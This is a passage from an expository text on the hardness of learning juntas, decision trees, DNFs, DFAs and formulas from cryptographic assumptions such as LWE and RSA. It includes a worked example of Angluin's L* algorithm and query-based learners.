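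Vardi started with Alice's decryption rule in Regev's cipher. That rule isn't a small junta, because Alice multiplies every digit of u by a digit of her secret. Vardi replaced u with tables of all the products she might need. Suppose q = 5 and the secret has only one digit. For u = 3, the table lists 3 × 0, 3 × 1, 3 × 2, 3 × 3 and 3 × 4 modulo 5, which are 0, 3, 1, 4 and 2. If Alice's secret digit is 2, she reads the third entry, 1, and doesn't need to multiply. For u = 4, the table is 0, 4, 3, 2, 1, and she reads the third entry again, which is 3. Eve can write out these tables too, since they depend only on u, but she doesn't know which entry to read.

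With one table per digit, Alice still has to read n entries. She can read fewer if each table covers a block of t digits and lists the result for every possible value of that block of the secret. Each table then has qᵗ entries, of which Alice reads one. For a secret of 100 digits modulo 5, the numbers are as follows.

| Digits per block | Tables | Entries in all tables | Entries that Alice reads |
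|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 500 | 100 |
| 2 | 50 | 1,250 | 50 |
| 5 | 20 | 62,500 | 20 |
| 10 | 10 | 97,656,250 | 10 |

Alice adds the entries she has read and subtracts the sum from w. Kearns and Valiant had used the same idea when they put the repeated squares into the input, but Vardi's longer inputs also leave Alice fewer numbers to combine.

A junta's size is measured in bits, so Vardi also shortened the numbers. Rough values are good enough because Alice only has to find out whether her result is near 0 or near q/2. If we place the numbers from 0 to q − 1 around a circle, 0 and q/2 are half a turn apart, and Alice makes a mistake only if the total error reaches about a quarter turn. Vardi chose the cipher's parameters so that the noise stays below an eighth of a turn. With J tables, he rounded w and every entry down to one of at least 64J evenly spaced points. Alice uses J + 1 of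 these numbers, and their rounding errors add up to less than 1/32 of a turn. Each number then takes log(64J) bits, rounded up. With ten tables that is 10 bits, however large q is, and Alice's rule depends on 11 × 10 = 110 bits.

Suppose someone has an efficient learner for such juntas. We receive a list of vectors and numbers and want to know whether it contains LWE samples or just random numbers. We treat the list as Alice's public key and encrypt random bits with it. We expand each ciphertext into rounded tables, label it with the encrypted bit, and give these examples to the learner with ε and δ both set to 0.1. Then we encrypt one more random bit and check whether the learner's hypothesis predicts it.

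If the list contains LWE samples, a small junta labels all the examples correctly, ignoring a vanishingly small chance that the errors in the list are unusually large. The learner succeeds with probability at least 0.9, and its hypothesis is then right on the new bit with probability at least 0.9, so the prediction is correct at least 81 percent of the time. But if the list is random, the new ciphertext reveals almost nothing about its bit. The list has so many rows that there are at least 2²ⁿ times as many selections of rows as possible ciphertexts. The sum of a random selection is therefore almost uniformly random, and adding half of q doesn't change that. Even a learner with unlimited time couldn't predict the bit correctly with probability above 1/2 + 2^(−n−1). We can use this gap of about 31 percentage points to distinguish LWE samples from random numbers.

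The argument also has to work for learners that use a huge number of examples. Vardi ensured this by bounding the noise for all selections of rows at once, so that no example is mislabelled if the key is good. We make all training examples from the list, so additional ones give no more information about the new bit.

### Thresholds and known algorithms

Longer blocks leave fewer relevant bits but make the tables enormous. If the secret has n digits and the examples have N bits, Alice needs J tables, where J is roughly proportional to (n log n)/log N, and the number of relevant bits is roughly proportional to J log J. That number is small only if N is nearly exponential in n. Our test for LWE samples takes at least N steps just to write down an example, so it contradicts only an assumption that rules out attacks that take that long. Vardi therefore couldn't use the weaker assumption of Klivans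 and Sherstov, which rules out only polynomial-time attacks.

Vardi considered two assumptions about LWE. The weaker one is that, for some fixed β between 1/2 and 1, no algorithm solves it in time 2^O(n^β). The stronger one is that no algorithm solves it in subexponential time, 2^o(n). Juntas have no polynomial-time learner if the number of relevant bits is at least proportional to the first two thresholds below, or grows faster than the third.

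| Assumption about LWE | Relevant bits out of N |
|---|---|
| No attack in time 2^O(n^β) with β = 2/3 | (log N)^(1/2) × (log log N)² |
| No attack in time 2^O(n^β) with β = 3/4 | (log N)^(1/3) × (log log N)² |
| No attack in time 2^o(n) | log log N × log log log N |

All three thresholds grow more slowly than log N. A junta on κ bits is a decision tree with at most 2^κ leaves, so decision trees are also hard to learn, even when the number of leaves grows more slowly than any fixed power of N. The same juntas are also DNFs with short terms, so Vardi's result is the first proof, assuming LWE, that polynomial-size DNFs are hard to learn.

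Among the best known algorithms, trying every set of κ bits takes time N^O(κ). Ehrenfeucht and Haussler found in 1989 that decision trees with s leaves can be learned in time N^O(log s), and Avrim Blum later noticed that an older algorithm by Rivest achieves the same. A tree with s leaves has a leaf at most log s steps from the top, so some AND of at most log s conditions fixes the answer. Rivest's algorithm tries all such ANDs until it finds one that is satisfied by at least one example and only by examples with the same label. It adds a rule giving that label to a list, removes those examples and repeats. The finished list ("if the first AND holds, answer 1; otherwise, if the second holds, answer 0; ...") fits all the data.

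For juntas on log N bits and trees with N leaves, both methods take time N^O(log N). When N = 1,000, N^(log N) is about 10³⁰, while N³ is a billion. Vardi showed that his stronger assumption rules out learners that take time N^o(log N/(log log N)²). So if LWE needs exponential time, the simple methods from the 1980s are close to the best possible.

These results are asymptotic and imply little about juntas of everyday size. For a secret of 1,000 digits, with q = 1,000² as in Vardi's proof and one digit per block, his formulas give examples with 16 billion bits, of which 16,016 matter. To bring the number of relevant bits below log N, the blocks would need 25 digits each, and a single example would have about 5 × 10¹⁵² bits. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a 10-junta on 1,000 bits is hard to learn.

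We also don't know whether juntas on only log log N bits are hard, or whether juntas become hard as soon as the number of relevant bits grows at all, as DNFs do when their number of terms grows. But the largest gap concerns uniformly random examples. Vardi's examples are far from uniform, because a single block of u determines a whole table. For q = 5 and one-digit blocks, each table is a list of five numbers, and only five of the 3,125 possible lists occur. On random bits, the tables would almost always be inconsistent, and Alice's rule would no longer decrypt anything.

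The fastest known algorithm for learning k-juntas from uniform examples, by Gregory Valiant, takes about N^(0.6k) steps. Some juntas are much easier to learn. If turning an input bit from 0 to 1 never turns the label from 1 to 0, each relevant bit correlates with the label, so a learner can find the relevant bits one at a time. But in a parity function on k bits, no smaller set of bits has any correlation with the label. Gaussian elimination can find a pure parity function, but not a junta that mixes parity with other operations. Any polynomial-time learner for DNFs or polynomial-size decision trees on uniform examples would also have to learn juntas on log N bits, so this obstacle matters for those larger classes too.

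### What if an assumption fails?

The following table shows which assumptions support which results. All of them concern random examples and improper learners.

| Assumed to be hard | Hard to learn as a result |
|---|---|
| RSA, quadratic residues or factoring | Formulas, DFAs and constant-depth threshold circuits (Kearns and Valiant) |
| LWE, in polynomial time | Intersections of Nᶜ halfspaces (Klivans and Sherstov) |
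| Lattice problems, in nearly exponential time | Intersections of more than log log N halfspaces (Tiegel) |
| LWE, in subexponential time | Small juntas, decision trees and DNFs (Vardi) |
| Refuting random K-SAT formulas | DNFs with more than log n terms (Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz), regular expressions (Attias and colleagues) |
| Predicting local generators | DNFs with any growing number of terms and DFAs (Daniely and Vardi), regular expressions (Attias and colleagues) |
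| Sparse noisy parities | DNFs (Applebaum, Bui and colleagues), regular expressions (Attias and colleagues) |

If factoring turned out to be easy, so would the other two problems in the first row, and Kearns and Valiant's proof would lose its basis. But their conclusion would still follow from any of the last four assumptions in the table, because each implies that DNFs are hard to learn. A DNF is itself a formula, a threshold circuit can compute it, and so can a DFA if the input is repeated. Only some results about learners with queries have no known basis other than factoring and its relatives. A fast factoring algorithm would remove one reason to think that formulas and DFAs are hard to learn, but it wouldn't give anyone a way to learn them.

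The AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced in a joint statement on 5 December that their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They named no algorithms, so outsiders can't tell from the statement whether any of Kearns and Valiant's three problems is affected. The companies did write that the weaknesses don't affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards institute, which rest on different mathematics. The main NIST standards use a relative of LWE, so the announcement gives no reason to doubt the results based on LWE. It also has no bearing on random K-SAT, local generators or sparse parities, because the internet's encryption doesn't depend on them.

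Another set of findings, which Anthropic and OpenAI describe as unrelated, comes closer to Vardi's assumption. In November 2026, Anthropic shared a quantum algorithm that solves some versions of Ring-LWE and Module-LWE, variants whose random vectors have extra algebraic structure to make keys shorter. It runs in quasi-polynomial time, far less than exponential. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) says that the attack exploits this structure, and that Anthropic had found no better attack on unstructured lattices, with or without a quantum computer. Vardi used plain LWE, which lacks this structure, so his assumption still stands.

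But Vardi's assumptions are more fragile than the one Klivans and Sherstov made. An algorithm that solved plain LWE in time 2^√n would refute both of his but not theirs, because 2^√n is more than polynomial. AI systems also find new attacks quickly. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes attacks on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, and on a weakened version of the AES cipher. Neither attack affects the assumptions in the table. The hardness of DNFs is better supported than that of small juntas because the evidence for it comes from several quite different problems.

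### Hardness from NP when examples are scarce

Assuming only that NP ≠ RP would be safer still. Applebaum, Barak and Xiao's barrier makes this unlikely to work for improper learners in general, but Blanc, Koch and colleagues got around it in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* (2025) by also limiting the number of examples the learner gets.

One concept class is built from SAT, the problem of finding an assignment that satisfies a logical formula. The class has one rule for each formula φ on n variables, and each rule takes as input a formula and a number i. If the input formula is φ, the rule outputs bit i of an encoded solution of φ; otherwise it outputs 0. If φ has no solution, the rule encodes a string of zeros instead. The encoding is error-correcting, so most of its bits are enough to recover the rest.

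A learner with unlimited time needs only a constant number of examples, because it can read φ from a single example and then solve it. A polynomial-time learner can't solve φ, but it can collect most of the encoded solution from a number of examples proportional to n. It can't learn from only about log n examples unless NP = RP. If it could, we could solve φ by making log n inputs that contain φ and running the learner on every possible labeling of them. There are only about n labelings, and from the correct one the learner would produce a hypothesis that contains the encoded solution. We could decode each hypothesis and check whether the result satisfies φ.

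Blanc and colleagues got a sharper result by assuming that SAT takes exponential time even for randomised algorithms. Under this assumption, for some constant c > 0, a learner with cn examples needs exponential time, but one with a constant factor more examples needs only linear time. A modified version of the class gives similar results for uniformly random examples. This difficulty disappears once the learner has enough data, whereas if local generators exist, no polynomial-time learner can learn DNFs with a growing number of terms, however many examples it collects.

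## How do queries make the same rules learnable?

DFAs, juntas and decision trees become easier to learn when the learner can ask well-chosen questions, but not when it only gets more random examples. Dana Angluin showed in 1987 that a learner with membership and equivalence queries can identify any DFA exactly, in time polynomial in the number of states and the length of the longest counterexample. Kearns and Valiant pointed out that this result and their own together prove, under their assumptions, that membership queries make learners more powerful.

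### States as rows of a table

Angluin's L* algorithm relies on the fact that what a DFA does with the rest of a string depends only on its current state. Fisman (2018), in *Inferring Regular Languages and ω-Languages*, explains this with an infinite table that has a row and a column for every string. The entry in row u and column v is 1 if the target accepts uv, which is u followed by v, and 0 otherwise. If two strings lead to the same state, their rows are identical, so the table for a DFA with n states has at most n different rows. By a theorem of Myhill and Nerode, the smallest DFA for the target has exactly one state for each different row.

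L* uses membership queries to fill in a small part of this table, called the observation table. It has a row for each string in a set S, whose strings represent states, and for each string formed by adding one symbol to the end of a string in S. It has a column for each ending in a set E. S and E initially contain only the empty string, λ.

Before L* can build a hypothesis, the table has to be closed and consistent. It is closed if every one-symbol extension of a string in S has the same row as some string in S. An extension with a new row leads to a state that S doesn't represent yet, so L* adds the extension to S. The table is consistent if any two strings in S with equal rows still have equal rows after the same symbol is appended to both. If appending some symbol gives different rows, the two original strings must lead to different states, and L* adds a column that separates them.

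The hypothesis has one state for each distinct row in S. It starts in the row of λ and accepts in the rows that have a 1 in column λ. From the row of u, the symbol a leads to the row of ua. Closedness guarantees that this next state exists, and consistency guarantees that it is the same for every u with that row.

### An example with four states

Yamamoto's *Learning Automata with Queries* runs L* on a DFA that accepts a string if it has an even number of a's and an even number of b's. The DFA accepts the empty string λ, because zero is even, and rejects a and b. The row of a therefore differs from the row of λ, so L* adds a to S and queries aa and ab.

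| String | In S? | λ |
|---|---|---|
| λ | yes | 1 |
| a | yes | 0 |
| b | no | 0 |
| aa | no | 1 |
| ab | no | 0 |

This table is closed and consistent. It gives a hypothesis with two states. Either symbol leads from state 1 to state 0; from state 0, a leads back to state 1 and b stays in state 0. The hypothesis rejects bb, which the target accepts, so suppose L* receives bb as a counterexample. L* adds bb and its prefix b to S and fills in the missing entries. Now a and b have the same row, 0, but aa has row 1 and ba has row 0. L* therefore adds the column a.

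| String | In S? | λ | a |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ | yes | 1 | 0 |
| a | yes | 0 | 1 |
| b | yes | 0 | 0 |
| bb | yes | 1 | 0 |
| aa | no | 1 | 0 |
| ab | no | 0 | 0 |
| ba | no | 0 | 0 |
| bba | no | 0 | 1 |
| bbb | no | 0 | 0 |

The new hypothesis has the states 10, 01 and 00. On abb it goes from 10 to 01, then to 00, then back to 10, so it accepts, although abb has only one a. With abb as the counterexample, L* adds ab and abb to S. Now b and ab share the row 00, but bb has the row 10 and abb has the row 01, so L* adds the column b to separate b from ab.

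| String | In S? | λ | a | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ | yes | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| a | yes | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| b | yes | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| ab | yes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| bb | yes | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| abb | yes | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| aa | no | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| ba | no | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| aba | no | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| bba | no | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| bbb | no | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| abba | no | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| abbb | no | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The table is closed and consistent again, and its four different rows give the following DFA.

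| State | Strings that lead there | Next state after a | Next state after b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (start, accepts) | even number of a's, even number of b's | 010 | 001 |
| 010 | odd number of a's, even number of b's | 100 | 000 |
| 001 | even number of a's, odd number of b's | 000 | 100 |
| 000 | odd number of a's, odd number of b's | 001 | 010 |

This is the target, so the third equivalence query returns "yes". L* has asked about 27 different strings.

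### Why L* stops

If the smallest DFA for the target has n states, the table never has more than n different rows. Every counterexample leads to at least one new row, so L* needs at most n equivalence queries.

Suppose a hypothesis with k states misclassifies a string t, and L* adds all prefixes of t to S. The table must then have more than k different rows once it is closed and consistent again. If it still had only k, every prefix of t would share its row with one of the strings that represented the old states. By consistency, each further symbol of t would lead to the same row as in the old hypothesis, so the old hypothesis would finish in the state that matches the row of t. Since the entry of t in column λ is its correct label, the old hypothesis would have classified t correctly, which is a contradiction.

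The first hypothesis has at least one state, and each later one has at least one more than the one before, so L* receives at most n − 1 counterexamples before it finds the target.

The number of membership queries depends on the length m of the longest counterexample. Each counterexample adds at most m strings to S, so S never has more than n + m(n − 1) strings. E never has more than n endings. With two symbols, the table has at most three rows for each string in S, which gives at most 3n(n + m(n − 1)) queries. For 64 states and counterexamples of up to 1,000 symbols, this bound is about 12 million.

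Ronald Rivest and Robert Schapire reduced this number by adding only one ending per counterexample. In the example, λ, a and b represent the three states of the second hypothesis. We can take longer and longer beginnings of the counterexample abb and replace each with the string that represents the state the hypothesis reaches after reading it.

| Beginning | Replacement | Resulting string | Correct label |
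|---|---|---|---|
| λ | λ | abb | 0 |
| a | a | abb | 0 |
| ab | b | bb | 1 |
| abb | λ | λ | 1 |

The first label in such a list is the correct label of the counterexample, and the last is the hypothesis's wrong answer, so the label has to change somewhere. Here it changes when b replaces ab before the ending b. In the hypothesis, ab and b lead to the same state, but the ending b shows that they should lead to different states. A binary search finds such a change with about log₂ m queries. *Exactly Learning Regular Languages Using Membership and Equivalence Queries*, from the University of Oxford, gives a bound of n log₂ m + 3n² for this version with two symbols, which is only about 13,000 for the 64-state example. Later versions replace the table with a tree of distinguishing endings. According to Fisman, one of these, TTT, outperforms the other variants in practice.

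### Random tests instead of equivalence queries

A real teacher can rarely confirm that a hypothesis is exactly right, so the learner tests it on random examples instead. To split δ among the tests, Angluin proposed testing the i-th hypothesis on

(1/ε) (ln(1/δ) + i ln 2)

examples, rounded up. A hypothesis with error above ε then passes the i-th test with probability at most δ/2ⁱ, and these probabilities add up to less than δ. For ε = δ = 0.01, the first test takes 530 examples and the 64th takes 4,897. A DFA with 64 states needs at most about 174,000 examples in all. The Occam bound for such DFAs was lower, at 69,800 examples, but it assumed a learner that could search up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ candidates. L* can process its examples and queries quickly on an ordinary computer.

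Membership queries alone aren't enough for exact learning. A DFA with n + 2 states can accept exactly one string, of length n. Angluin showed that finding this string can take 2ⁿ − 1 queries if the learner gets no counterexamples. A PAC learner avoids this problem. If the string is common among the random examples, the learner will soon see it, and if it is rare, a hypothesis that rejects everything is accurate enough. Equivalence queries alone aren't enough either, unless the teacher always returns the first counterexample in dictionary order, as Fisman notes.

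L* can also learn other rules that small DFAs can compute. For example, a DFA can evaluate a halfspace with small whole-number weights by keeping a running total as it reads the input bits. If the absolute values of the weights and threshold add up to W, the DFA needs about nW states for n bits. To evaluate k halfspaces at once, it tracks k totals and needs about (nW)ᵏ states. L* can therefore learn intersections of any fixed number of such halfspaces in polynomial time.

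Engineers use the method to learn how existing devices and programs behave. They feed a system sequences of inputs, record its outputs, and compare the learned automaton with the specification. Fisman lists bank cards, network protocols and botnet protocols among the applications. The standard method works only on systems that can be reset to their starting state before each query.

### Why L* doesn't break RSA

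L* can learn any small DFA, but Eve can't use it to learn the DFA that decrypts Alice's messages because she can't answer its membership queries. She can make random examples by choosing a message first and then encrypting it. But in a membership query, the learner chooses the ciphertext, and the answer is the last bit of its decryption, which Eve can't find without Alice's key.

In *When Won't Membership Queries Help?*, Angluin and Kharitonov identify membership queries with a chosen-ciphertext attack, in which an attacker obtains the decryptions of ciphertexts she has chosen. Kearns and Valiant assumed only that RSA is secure against someone who has the public key. If Alice also answered questions about the last bits of messages, Eve could recover any intercepted message without a learner, by using Alice's answers in the earlier attack instead of a hypothesis's predictions.

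Queries reveal even more about the toy RSA rule, which takes a list of repeated squares. Alice multiplies the first, second, fourth and fifth numbers in the list, takes the remainder modulo 55 and outputs its last bit. A learner who doesn't know which positions she uses can find out by submitting lists in which one number is 2 and the rest are 1. The product is 2 if Alice uses the position of the 2 and 1 if she doesn't, so the learner can tell from the label whether she uses it.

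| List in the query | Product | Label | Bit of the secret exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 (for 1) |
| 1, 2, 1, 1, 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 (for 2) |
| 1, 1, 2, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 (for 4) |
| 1, 1, 1, 2, 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 (for 8) |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 (for 16) |

Five queries reveal that the exponent is 11011 in binary, which is 1 + 2 + 8 + 16 = 27. The same method needs about 2,048 queries for a 2,048-bit key.

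No ciphertext produces any of these lists, because their numbers aren't successive squares. The attack works only if Alice's rule multiplies the numbers without checking them. Kearns and Valiant labelled every such list 0, which would hide the exponent. But a small DFA can't reject every invalid input. The DFAs in their proof read many copies of the same input, and to check that the copies agree, a DFA would have to store the whole first copy. For n-bit copies, this takes at least 2ⁿ states, so, as Angluin and Kharitonov note, a polynomial-size DFA can't recognise such repeated strings.

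So a small DFA must sometimes treat strings whose copies disagree as if they were valid, and its answers on them reveal how it works. The earlier DFA for "(x₃ AND x₁) OR x₂" reads x₃ in the first copy of the input, x₁ in the second and x₂ in the third. It accepts 101101101. If a learner changes x₁ from 1 to 0 only in the second copy, the DFA rejects, but the same change in only the first or third copy has no effect. The learner can conclude that the DFA reads x₁ in the second copy. On valid inputs all three copies change together, so random examples never show which copy the DFA reads x₁ from.

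Rivest gives another example of how much queries can help an attacker. In Michael Rabin's signature scheme, forging a signature with only the public key is as hard as factoring the modulus N, but an attacker who can get signatures on messages she chooses can factor N. In the simplest version, a signature is a square root of the message modulo N. The attacker squares a number and asks for a signature on the result. The signer can't tell which root she started from, so about half the time the signature is a root that reveals a factor, as with the roots 9 and 2 in the earlier example.

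### Juntas

The learner can find a junta's relevant bits with the binary search used for the 3-junta on 1,000 bits, starting from two inputs with different labels. To find a new relevant bit each time, it has to start from two inputs that also agree on all the relevant bits it already knows.

Suppose 20 bits out of a million matter. These bits have 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible settings. If the learner queries about 19.4 million random inputs, every setting occurs among them with a probability of at least 99 percent. In that case, as long as the learner is missing a relevant bit, the sample contains two inputs that agree on every relevant bit found so far but have different labels. Such a pair exists because two settings that differ only in the missing bit have different labels, and both occur in the sample. A binary search over the bits where the two inputs differ, of which there are at most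 a million, takes at most 20 queries, so the learner finds all 20 relevant bits with at most 400 more queries. It can then read the complete truth table from its sample.

A passive learner could receive the same 19.4 million labelled inputs, but it couldn't make the 400 follow-up queries. A million bits have about 4 × 10¹⁰¹ subsets of size 20, far too many to try. Even Gregory Valiant's faster algorithm for uniform examples would need around 10⁷² steps.

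In general, the truth table for k relevant bits has 2ᵏ entries, which is polynomial in the number of input bits N if k is proportional to log N. If Vardi's assumptions about LWE hold, no polynomial-time algorithm can learn juntas of this size from random examples. But in Vardi's juntas, the relevant bits are the table entries that Alice reads, and their positions reveal her secret. Eve would again have to decrypt chosen ciphertexts to answer the queries, so she can't use this method to solve LWE.

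Guijarro, Lavin and Raghavan (1999), in *Exact learning when irrelevant variables abound*, showed that a learner can exactly learn any rule with O(log N) relevant bits in polynomial time using membership queries fixed in advance, without adapting them to earlier answers. Their algorithm also finds the smallest decision tree for the rule. They proved that equivalence queries alone aren't enough if the hypotheses have to be decision trees or take one of several other forms.

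### Decision trees

A decision tree can have few leaves but use too many bits for a truth table. The method for learning such trees builds on Angluin's algorithm for monotone DNFs, which are DNFs without NOT. For the target "(x₁ AND x₂) OR x₃" on four bits, the first hypothesis always outputs 0, and an equivalence query might return the counterexample 1101. The learner tries changing each 1 to a 0 and keeps the change if a membership query still returns 1. It can't change x₁ or x₂, but it can change x₄, which leaves 1100 and gives the term "x₁ AND x₂". Each counterexample yields another term this way. A target with m terms and n variables takes at most m + 1 equivalence queries and mn membership queries.

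Nader Bshouty extended this idea to decision trees in *Exact Learning via the Monotone Theory* (1993). His learner picks an input *a* that the tree rejects. It then takes an input that the tree accepts and changes its bits to match *a*, one at a time, for as long as the tree still accepts it. The learner builds a term from the bits that still differ from *a*. An example is the tree "if x₁ is 1, output the opposite of x₂; otherwise output x₃", which has two accepting and two rejecting leaves.

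| Rejected input a | Formula the learner builds |
|---|---|
| 000 | x₁ OR x₃ |
| 110 | NOT x₂ OR (NOT x₁ AND x₃) |

Each formula accepts some inputs that the tree rejects, but the AND of the two formulas is equivalent to the tree. If a hypothesis wrongly accepts an input, the learner uses that input as another a. If it wrongly rejects one, the learner adds terms to the formulas that reject it. Every a comes from a different rejecting leaf, and each formula needs at most one term per accepting leaf. So with r rejecting and s accepting leaves, the learner makes at most rs + r + 1 equivalence queries, which is seven for this tree.

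This doesn't work for all small DNFs, because some require too many inputs a. For example, a DNF with 2m terms can check whether two m-bit strings differ. It rejects exactly the 2ᵐ pairs of equal strings, and the learner would need a separate formula for each. *On Exact Learning of d-Monotone Functions* (Bshouty, 2025) applies related ideas to rules that combine d monotone functions in an arbitrary way. With n input bits, learning takes time n(n + 1)/2 × (size/d + 1)ᵈ, where "size" is the size of the target's representation. This is polynomial for any fixed d.

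Eyal Kushilevitz and Yishay Mansour published a different algorithm in 1993 that uses only membership queries but guarantees low error only on uniformly random inputs. It looks for parity functions correlated with the target, where the correlation is the fraction of inputs on which the two agree minus the fraction on which they disagree. Only four of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ parity functions are correlated with the earlier rule on 1,000 bits, "if x₁ is 1, output the opposite of x₃₇₅; otherwise output x₈₈₈".

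| Parity of | Agreement with the rule | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| x₃₇₅ | 25% | −1/2 |
| x₈₈₈ | 75% | 1/2 |
| x₁ and x₃₇₅ | 75% | 1/2 |
| x₁ and x₈₈₈ | 75% | 1/2 |

If we write the labels 0 and 1 as +1 and −1, the rule equals the sum of these four parity functions, each multiplied by its correlation. For any decision tree with s leaves, the absolute values of the correlations add up to at most s. A lemma in the Hebrew University's *Kushilevitz-Mansour algorithm for learning decision trees* implies that s²/ε parity functions are enough to predict the tree with error at most ε. A tree with 100 leaves therefore needs at most a million parity functions for an error of 1 percent.

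To find these parity functions, the algorithm groups all parity functions by which of the first j bits they include. The squared correlations add up to 1, so only a few groups can have a large total. The algorithm discards the rest, splits the remaining groups according to the next bit, and continues until each group contains a single parity function. It estimates a group's total from pairs of inputs that agree on every bit after the j-th. A learner with membership queries can construct such pairs, but two random 1,000-bit inputs agree on the last 990 bits with probability 2⁻⁹⁹⁰.

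Membership queries can also identify shallow trees exactly. Bshouty and Haddad-Zaknoon (2019), in *Adaptive Exact Learning of Decision Trees from Membership Queries*, compare earlier algorithms for trees of depth d, in which every path tests at most d bits. Kushilevitz and Mansour's deterministic method needs about 2¹⁸ᵈ log n queries, while Vitaly Feldman's randomised one needs roughly 2²ᵈ log n. At depth 10, the factor multiplying log n is about 10⁵⁴ for the deterministic method and about a million for Feldman's. Bshouty and Haddad-Zaknoon improved on both. They mention drug development as an application.

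In many other applications, nobody can label the inputs that a learner constructs. *On Using Extended Statistical Queries to Avoid Membership Queries* (Bshouty and Feldman, 2002) therefore presents a version of Kushilevitz and Mansour's algorithm that needs averages over many inputs instead of individual labels. But the learner still has to choose the distribution of these inputs.

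## Which rules stay hard even with queries?

Queries make DFAs, small juntas and decision trees learnable. But if one-way functions exist, no efficient learner can learn polynomial-size circuits, even if it can query any input. Formulas, DNFs and regular expressions also stay hard under similar assumptions.

### Functions that look random to anyone who queries them

Pseudorandom functions have small circuits, so an efficient learner for polynomial-size circuits could be used to build a test that distinguishes them from truly random functions. This holds even if the learner makes membership queries, because the test can evaluate the function on any input the learner requests.

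Suppose the inputs have 128 bits, the learner succeeds with ε = δ = 0.1, and we check its hypothesis on one more random input. If the function is pseudorandom, the hypothesis is right with probability at least 0.81. If the function is truly random and the learner has seen T labels, this probability is at most 1/2 + T/2¹²⁹, because the learner can do no better than guess when it hasn't seen the input's label. Even for T = 2⁶⁰, this bound exceeds 1/2 by less than 10⁻²⁰.

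The same proof works for any class that contains a pseudorandom family. Servedio reports that Naor and Reingold built such a family from depth-five circuits of majority gates, assuming that factoring Blum integers is hard. Michael Kharitonov had shown in 1993 that Boolean formulas are hard to learn with queries, even on uniformly random inputs, if any of Kearns and Valiant's three problems is hard. But L* learns DFAs with queries, so no family of small DFAs is pseudorandom. The pseudorandomness proof therefore can't work for DFAs.

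### Ciphers that survive chosen ciphertexts

Kearns and Valiant's attacker had only Alice's public key, but Angluin and Kharitonov needed a cipher that stays secure even if Alice first decrypts any ciphertexts that Eve sends her. Naor and Yung had recently constructed one, in which Bob encrypts each bit under two of Alice's public keys and attaches a proof that both ciphertexts contain the same bit. Alice rejects ciphertexts without a valid proof. Since both secret keys then give the same answer, someone with only the first key could answer all of Eve's requests, so the answers can't help her break the second key.

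Eve can run a learner that makes queries, using Alice's decryptions as the answers. A successful learner would predict the bit in a new ciphertext with probability at least 3/4, but the cipher's security allows only a negligible advantage over guessing. So no efficient learner exists for a class that can express Alice's decryption rule. Small formulas and constant-depth threshold circuits can express it with Kearns and Valiant's method of moving work into the input. Both classes therefore stay hard to learn with queries if any of the three number-theoretic problems is hard.

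Limiting the connectives in formulas rarely makes them learnable. *Fitting and Learning Basis-Restricted Propositional Formulas* (ten Cate, 2026) classifies formulas by the connectives they may use, completing a proof that Victor Dalmau had given for circuits. Under the same assumptions, such a class is learnable with queries only if its formulas use just AND, just OR, or just XOR and NOT, apart from the constants 0 and 1. These classes can also be learned without queries.

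Formulas with only AND and OR are therefore hard. To prove this, we can replace every "NOT x" in an ordinary formula with a new input y. In the random examples, y is always the opposite of x, but a learner may query inputs where x and y are equal, and the answers could reveal something about the formula. For a single pair, ten Cate prevents this by using

(x AND y) OR (formula AND (x OR y)).

If x and y are both 1, this outputs 1, and if both are 0, it outputs 0, whatever the original formula is. The learner could have worked out these answers itself.

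### From one automaton to several

This protection doesn't work for a single small DFA. Queries to the earlier DFA for "(x₃ AND x₁) OR x₂" revealed which of the three copies of the input it reads x₁ from.

Suppose we add three more DFAs, one for each bit, and accept a string only if all four accept it. The DFA for x₁ stores the value of x₁ from the first copy and rejects if x₁ differs in another copy. The other two do the same for x₂ and x₃. Each needs at most 20 states. Together, the four DFAs accept 101101101, but they reject 001101101, 101001101 and 101101001. The string is now always rejected if x₁ changes in a single copy, so the learner can't tell which copy matters.

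For n input bits, this takes n + 1 small DFAs. Angluin and Kharitonov conclude that intersections of DFAs are hard to learn with queries. Unions are hard too, because a union can accept every string whose copies disagree. Nondeterministic automata (NFAs) accept a string if any sequence of choices leads to acceptance. They are also hard to learn, because an NFA can compute a union by first choosing which DFA to run.

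This result requires the number of DFAs to grow with the input. L* can still learn an intersection of any fixed number of DFAs, because one larger DFA can track all their states. Two 64-state DFAs combine into one with at most 4,096 states, but ten may need about 10¹⁸ states.

A read-once formula, in which each variable appears at most once, is hard to learn from random examples but easy to learn with queries. An AND of three read-once formulas, however, is as hard to learn as a general formula. The first evaluates the general formula, giving every occurrence of a variable its own copy, as Kearns and Valiant did. The other two check that the copies agree. For four copies a, b, c and d, the conditions "a implies b", "b implies c", "c implies d" and "d implies a" guarantee that they do. The first and third conditions form one read-once formula, and the second and fourth form the other. Angluin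 and Kharitonov left open whether an AND of two is hard.

They also point out that single DFAs become hard to learn again if the learner may query only inputs that can occur as examples. L* depends on answers about strings that would never occur as examples.

### Signatures make queries useless

Angluin and Kharitonov didn't have a small DNF for the decryption rule, so they used digital signatures to study DNFs. Alice signs messages with a secret key, and anyone can check her signatures with a public key. In a secure scheme, nobody else can produce a valid signature on a new message, even after seeing her signatures on other messages they chose.

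The proof is easier to state for CNFs, which are ANDs of ORs. Negating a DNF gives a CNF, so the two classes are equally hard to learn. From any CNF φ on inputs x, we can build a larger CNF whose input consists of x, a signature, and a step-by-step record of the signature check. The larger CNF outputs 1 if φ(x) is 1, the signature is valid and the record is correct. Each step in the record depends on only a few bits, so a few short ORs can check it, which keeps the CNF small.

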